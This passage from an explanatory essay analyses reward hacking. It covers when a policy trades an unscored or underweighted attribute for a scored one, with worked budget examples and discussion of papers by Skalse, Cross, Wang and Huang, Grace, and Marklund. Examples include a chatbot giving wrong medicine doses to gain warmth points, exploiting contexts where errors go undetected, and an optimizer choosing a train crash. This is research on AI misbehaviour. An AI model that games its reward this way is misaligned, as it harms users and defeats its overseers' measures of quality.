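Suppose a policy can give up some of attribute k to gain some of attribute j, because both draw on the same limited resource. Let r_k and r_j be the score responses per unit, and let c_k and c_j be the amounts of the resource that one unit of each attribute uses. Lowering k by a small amount ε frees c_k × ε of the resource, which is enough to raise j by c_k × ε / c_j. The score loses r_k × ε and gains r_j × c_k × ε / c_j, so

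change in score = c_k × ε × (r_j/c_j − r_k/c_k)

The swap raises the score exactly when j's response per unit of resource exceeds k's. It harms the person when k's value to them per unit of resource exceeds j's.

For example, suppose a chatbot can reason for only a limited number of tokens before it answers. Each 100 tokens can be used either to raise the chance of a right dose by 10 percentage points or to raise the warmth of the answer by one point. If a right dose adds 1.5 to the score and a point of warmth adds 0.2, then 100 tokens raise the expected score by 0.15 when used on the dose and by 0.2 when used on warmth. The chatbot therefore scores higher by taking less care over the dose, even though a right dose adds far more to the score than a point of warmth.

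If r_k is zero, the condition holds for every scored attribute that competes with k, however small that attribute's response is. Whether k is unseen or unused affects only how long r_k stays zero. An unused attribute is still encoded, so it may start to affect the score once the policy's answers become unusual.

If r_k is negative, the policy doesn't even need a competing attribute, as with the feeding robot's spoon behind the person's head.

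### A budget of ten

A small example shows how much protection a positive response gives. Two attributes, x and y, share a budget of 10, and the person's utility is √x + √y. The best split is 5 each, for a utility of 4.47. The table shows the split a policy chooses when it maximizes different scores.

| Score | x | y | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x + √y | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| √x | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
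| √x + 0.1√y | 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 |
| √x + 0.9√y | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.47 |
| x + 0.9y | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
| √x + 0.1y | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
| √x + 0.2y | 6.25 | 3.75 | 4.44 |

Whether a weight of 0.9 on y sends y to zero depends on the form of the score. In x + 0.9y, moving a unit from y to x always gains 0.1, so the policy does so until y runs out. In √x + 0.9√y, the score becomes more sensitive to y as y becomes scarce. The policy stops when a little more x would raise the score as much as a little more y, and the person loses almost nothing. Even a weight of 0.1 then keeps y slightly above zero.

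The last two scores have a threshold. When x is 10, the response of √x is about 0.16 per unit. A constant response of 0.1 to y is too small to prevent the extreme, but a constant response of 0.2 is enough.

The cost function can have the same effect as a curved score. In the recommender example, a constant weight of 0.1 on diversity kept diversity at about 0.70, because when the cost function is a sum of squares, raising an attribute by a given amount adds less to the total the closer the attribute is to zero.

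A dose is either right or wrong, so the policy's average score rises linearly with its share of right doses. If each wrong dose loses 1.5 points, going from 1% right doses to none lowers the average as much as going from 100% to 99%. Any extra pressure to keep the last right doses therefore has to come from their taking fewer resources, for instance if the policy gets the easiest questions right with hardly any reasoning.

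### Attributes that count only in some contexts

Suppose the score is √x + √y in prose but √x + c in tables, where c is a fixed credit that doesn't depend on y. The highest possible score is 4.47 in prose and 3.16 + c in a table. A policy that is free to choose the format will therefore write tables only if c is above 1.31.

The result depends on how much credit the reward model gives for an attribute it doesn't check. If it gives none (c = 0), the policy writes prose and y stays at 5. If it gives the full credit that a y of 5 would earn (c = 2.24), the policy switches to tables and y falls to zero. The reward model that penalized wrong doses only in prose gave full credit in tables, since it scored a wrong dose there as high as a right one. Any reward model that subtracts points for the errors it detects will also give full credit wherever it fails to detect them.

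The policy must also be able to reach the context where the response is low. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that exposure to a faulty score depends on whether a method can produce the rewarded behavior and favor it. If a score rewards length regardless of correctness, training can make a model wordier, selection can keep the wordiest of several answers, and a prompt optimizer can add an instruction to elaborate. None of these methods requires knowledge of the fault. But a policy that never writes tables cannot learn that tables score well, and an answer that starts with probability zero stays at zero under the tilt formula. Sometimes the policy has no choice of context, because the user asks for a table.

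### Scores that rise with every attribute

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study scores that omit no attribute people care about. Their "tradeoff proxy" rises with every such attribute but may trade them off at the wrong rates. In their example, a restaurant's AI system is scored on both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. The score rises with both, but it can still be highest when the system serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is at its minimum.

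Their theorem concerns the frontier, the set of states where raising one attribute means lowering another. If the possible states are bounded, some tradeoff proxy will drive utility to a given level or below exactly when some point on the frontier has utility that low. In the budget example, the frontier is every split that uses up the budget, and its worst points are (10, 0) and (0, 10), where utility is 3.16. A score that rises with both attributes, such as x + 0.9y, can therefore lower utility to 3.16 but no further.

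Omitting an attribute gives no such guarantee. Suppose x can't exceed 6. A policy that maximizes √x sets x to 6 and gains nothing by putting the other 4 units into y, so utility may be as low as 2.45. Adding 0.001√y to the score makes the policy allocate those units to y, which raises utility to 4.45. A tiny weight can therefore fully protect an attribute that doesn't compete with a heavily weighted one, though it does little for an attribute that does.

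The theorem shows only that a bad tradeoff proxy exists. Cross and colleagues do not estimate how likely training is to produce one.

A score that includes everything people care about can also go wrong by rewarding something extra. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a proxy that also rewards a step on the way to a goal. In its main example, reaching the goal gives a large reward M, and the proxy adds M/20 for being at the intermediate step. Suppose M is 100 and a policy that pursues the goal reaches it once every 100 time steps. That policy earns about 1 point per time step, while staying at the intermediate step earns 5. The policy that maximizes the average proxy reward therefore stays at the intermediate step and never reaches the goal.

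### Dropping a room and flattening the weights

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues compare omission with misweighting, using the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward, not counting ties.

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy | Hackable? |
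|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes, it prefers the attic alone to the other two rooms |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes, it prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone |

By this definition, a proxy that omits one room is not hackable when all three are equally valuable, but a proxy that weights the rooms equally is hackable when the kitchen is worth more than the other two together. A proxy that isn't hackable may still give a poor result. With the proxy (1, 1, 0), the robot gets no reward for cleaning the kitchen, so it may leave the kitchen dirty even when it has plenty of time.

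When the true values are 1, 1.5 and 3, the flattened proxy loses points only if time is short, while a proxy that drops the kitchen can lose points even if the robot has time for every room. With time for every room, the flattened proxy makes the robot clean all three, but the proxy that drops the kitchen can lose the kitchen's 3 points. If the robot has time for either the kitchen or the other two rooms, both proxies make it choose the other two, for 2.5 points instead of 3.

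These results assume that the robot follows a fixed plan. If it can act at random, even (1, 1, 0) is hackable when all rooms are worth 1. A policy that cleans only the attic, and only 10% of the time, gets a proxy score of 0.1 and a true value of 0.1. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen gets a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all random policies are available, two reward functions avoid hackability only if one is constant or both rank every policy the same way. Chatbots sample their words at random, so almost every imperfect reward model is probably hackable in this sense. Calling a reward model hackable therefore doesn't distinguish a missing attribute from a slightly wrong weight.

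### Does a single number cover only one attribute?

A standard reward model returns one number, however many attributes people care about. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that it therefore covers only one dimension of quality. If they are right, every such model omits all the other dimensions.

Their model adapts a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers with several tasks shift effort towards the ones their employer can measure. An AI system divides a limited amount of effort among N dimensions of quality, with diminishing returns in each. The developer gives dimension i a weight of wᵢ. The evaluation covers only K of the dimensions, with weights rᵢ. The system then acts as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of quality, with these weights:

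- covered dimension: λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ
- uncovered dimension: (1 − λ)wᵢ

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation, rather than the developer's own objective, drives the system's behavior. Wang and Huang prove that dimensions the evaluation doesn't cover never get more effort than the developer would want and usually get less, and that total value falls.

This conclusion is milder than the classic one. In the budget example, suppose the evaluation covers only x, with a weight of 1. If λ is 0.5, the system's weights are 1 and 0.5, and it chooses x = 8 and y = 2. If λ is 0.9, the weights are 1 and 0.1, and it chooses x = 9.9 and y = 0.1. The omitted attribute never reaches zero, because the model assumes that the developer's objective already has some influence on the system.

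Wang and Huang also propose a "distortion index", the system's weight on a dimension divided by the developer's. They state that, for covered dimensions with equal returns to effort across all dimensions, an index above 1 means too much effort and an index below 1 means too little. The budget example contradicts this. If the evaluation gives x a weight of 0.8 and λ is 0.5, the index for x is 0.9, so by their rule x should get too little effort. But the system spends 7.6 on x, well above the ideal 5, because the index for y is only 0.5. Whether an attribute gets too much or too little effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other attributes, not on whether it is above 1, as in the swap condition.

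Wang and Huang prove that evaluation covers a shrinking share of quality as an AI system gets more tools, because every pair of tools can interact in a way that needs checking. If every pair does interact, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools create at least 5,050. A developer who can run five checks per tool covers at most 91% of the 55 and at most 10% of the 5,050. They make their claim about single numbers in reply to the objection that one reward model could judge the whole result at once. A single score, they answer, gives the system "exactly one dimension of feedback". The system can therefore improve only in the direction in which the score rises fastest, and every direction at right angles to it is uncontrolled.

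The developer's own objective is a counterexample, because in their model it is a weighted sum, which is also a single number. If the evaluation used that sum as its score, the system would maximize exactly what the developer wants, with no distortion. Similarly, √x + √y is one number, and maximizing it gives the ideal split of 5 and 5.

The argument about directions does not account for the fact that the direction of fastest increase changes from point to point. At (9, 1), the score √x + √y rises three times as fast with y as with x, and at (1, 9) it rises three times as fast with x as with y. From either point, following the direction of fastest increase along the budget line leads the policy to (5, 5). Small moves along the line from there barely change the score, but only because (5, 5) is the maximum on the line.

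Wang and Huang's extension to non-linear scores also conflicts with the claim. It replaces each weight rᵢ with the score response, which is the score's rate of change in dimension i. A score covers each attribute to which it has a non-zero response, so a single output can cover every attribute.

A single number loses information. The splits (9, 1) and (1, 9) both score 4, so a developer can't tell from the score which attribute is low, and a policy may need more samples to learn what raises the score. But this affects how quickly and reliably training finds the best policy, not which policy is best. Whether one reward model can cover thousands of interactions between tools depends on how well it generalizes. The scratching robot's network had all the necessary inputs but apparently never combined them, which is a reason to doubt that one model can cover so many interactions.

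### Do texts satisfy the other assumptions?

The classic conclusion requires more than a score that doesn't respond to the omitted attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the attributes can change separately, that they compete for a scarce resource, and that the score always rises with the attributes it includes. Texts only partly satisfy these assumptions.

The classic argument assumes that any state with less of some attribute and the same amount of the others is possible. This is easy to achieve for a dose, since changing "240 mg" to "480 mg" doesn't affect tone or layout. The argument also requires that small changes be possible. Although a single answer can't be slightly less right about a dose, a policy can meet this requirement by giving the wrong dose 1% more often.

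**A scarce resource.** Replacing 240 with 480 frees no space for anything the score rewards, because the two answers are equally long. Trading an omitted attribute for a rewarded one works better when the omitted attribute takes up space, as warnings and caveats do, and the answer has a length limit. It also works if getting the dose right takes resources that the policy could use elsewhere, such as reasoning tokens or network capacity. If the policy gains nothing by getting doses wrong, a zero response leaves the odds of a right dose unchanged, as the tilt formula showed.

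Some attributes conflict by their nature. A more complete answer is usually less concise, so optimizing a score that rewards completeness and does not depend on length will reduce conciseness even if effort is unlimited.

The proof assumes that more of a scored attribute always means a higher score. This assumption can fail when a score has a maximum, as a rubric score does at 100%. Suppose the score is √x up to x = 4 and stays at 2 from there on. A policy that starts at (3, 7) moves one unit from y to x and stops at (4, 6), because further moves would not raise the score. Utility there is 4.45, even though the score does not depend on y. The assumption also fails for scores that rise and then fall, or that rise only in some contexts, as with hedging.

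**Correlated attributes.** The score response is defined with all other attributes fixed, but a policy often can't hold them fixed. In Wang and Huang's example, reasoning effort makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. If the evaluation covers only coherence, the effort put into coherence may also improve accuracy. They conclude that such correlations reduce the distortion, but that only perfect correlation removes it.

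In the budget example, suppose y is the effort a policy spends on checking facts, and the score is √x plus a reward for coherence. If checking also makes the answer more coherent, adding 0.5√y to the score, the policy chooses x = 8 and y = 2. Utility is then 4.24 instead of 3.16, although the score doesn't respond to accuracy itself. To judge a swap, we therefore need the total effect on the score of giving up an attribute, including the effect of everything that changes with it.

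This protection lasts only while the two attributes stay linked. If the policy learns to write coherently without checking any facts, checking no longer adds to the score, and y falls to zero. The same happened with the worked calculations that an annotator took as a sign that the dose was right. Correlation can also hurt an attribute. If careful answers tend to sound less confident and the score rewards confidence, the policy can raise its score by being less careful, even without a shared budget.

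### Do learned models leave out major parts?

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives a reason to expect that a trained reward model will rarely have a zero response to something important. She responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who argued that human values are fragile because leaving out one component could ruin the result. In his example, a system whose goals didn't include boredom might repeat a single perfect moment forever.

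Grace answers that one could equally call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose looks wrong. But image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might leave it out, and Grace thinks a person writing down human values from memory makes the same kind of mistake. A system that learns from a lot of data is more likely to get many things slightly wrong, and we can infer little about small errors from an argument about setting one component to zero.

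The budget example partly supports her. Using a weight of 0.9 instead of 1 on √y lowers utility by less than 0.01. Near the best split, if the person shifts a little of the budget between the attributes, they gain from one almost exactly what they lose from the other, so small errors in the weights do little harm. But this depends on the shape of the score, since maximizing x + 0.9y, which has the same weight, puts the whole budget into one attribute.

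Her argument also applies only to things the data contains. A generator trained on photographs cropped above the mouth would never draw a mouth, however many it had. The same limit applied to the feeding network without information about the food, and it applies to any reward model whose annotators can't see an attribute.

A common reply to Grace is that generating a face and scoring an answer are different tasks. A face generator draws samples that resemble its training data, so it mostly produces typical faces. Training a policy against a reward model means searching for the highest score. The closest equivalent for faces would be searching for the image that a face-recognizing network rates as most face-like. Such searches tend to produce strange patterns instead of normal faces, so a network can be accurate on typical examples and still give its highest score to something bizarre.

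Cross and colleagues give a small example of this difference. Two trains approach a junction, and an AI system sets two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. A score that is exactly right about the three safe settings but gives the crash 1.0 will lead an optimizer to choose the crash. They also generalize this to continuous worlds, proving that a learned score can have its maximum at the worst possible state no matter how rarely its error exceeds a given tolerance. The proof adds a thin spike to the true values at that state. They say this construction is not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural scores that pass a strict accuracy test to be well aligned, but their theorem doesn't show how likely a catastrophic one is.

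A rare error matters more the harder the policy is optimized. Suppose the starting policy causes the crash once in a million times and otherwise chooses the best setting. The tilt formula multiplies the odds of a crash by exp(0.1/β). When β is 0.1, a crash is only about 2.7 times as likely as before, but when β is about 0.007, it is as likely as the best setting. A penalty for moving away from typical behavior therefore makes a policy more like Grace's face generator, but it also makes good but unusual answers less likely.

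The reply shows that a learned score can be dangerously wrong without omitting any attribute. The junction score responds correctly to the switches at every setting but one. This error is closer to using an attribute inconsistently than to omitting it, so the swap argument doesn't apply to it.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, take this further with a model that has no attributes at all. People assign a value to each whole outcome, and developers pass on a limited number of bits of information about those values, for example through comparisons. Most outcomes are worth little, and the AI system can bring about only some of them, which the developers can't predict. The developers therefore have to identify enough good outcomes in advance for at least one to be achievable. Marklund and colleagues prove that

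bits needed ≥ (1 / attainability) × difficulty

Attainability is the highest chance, for any single outcome, that a capable system trying to bring it about would succeed. Difficulty measures how far the required value exceeds what the system would achieve by optimizing an unrelated score. Suppose the required value is 0.5, an unrelated score would lead to about 0.001, and attainability is one in a million. The difficulty is then about 4 bits, so the developers need at least 4 million bits. A comparison label carries at most one bit, so they would need at least 4 million comparisons.

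The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. Another version allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. This is probably too pessimistic for text, because attributes make generalization between groups possible. A reward model that has learned to penalize wrong doses of one medicine may also penalize wrong doses of another.

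Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result under a mild condition. No matter how few bits the developers can provide, there is a score that, when optimized by a limited amount, produces a better policy than the best one chosen without any information. The proof doesn't give developers a way to tell when to stop optimizing.
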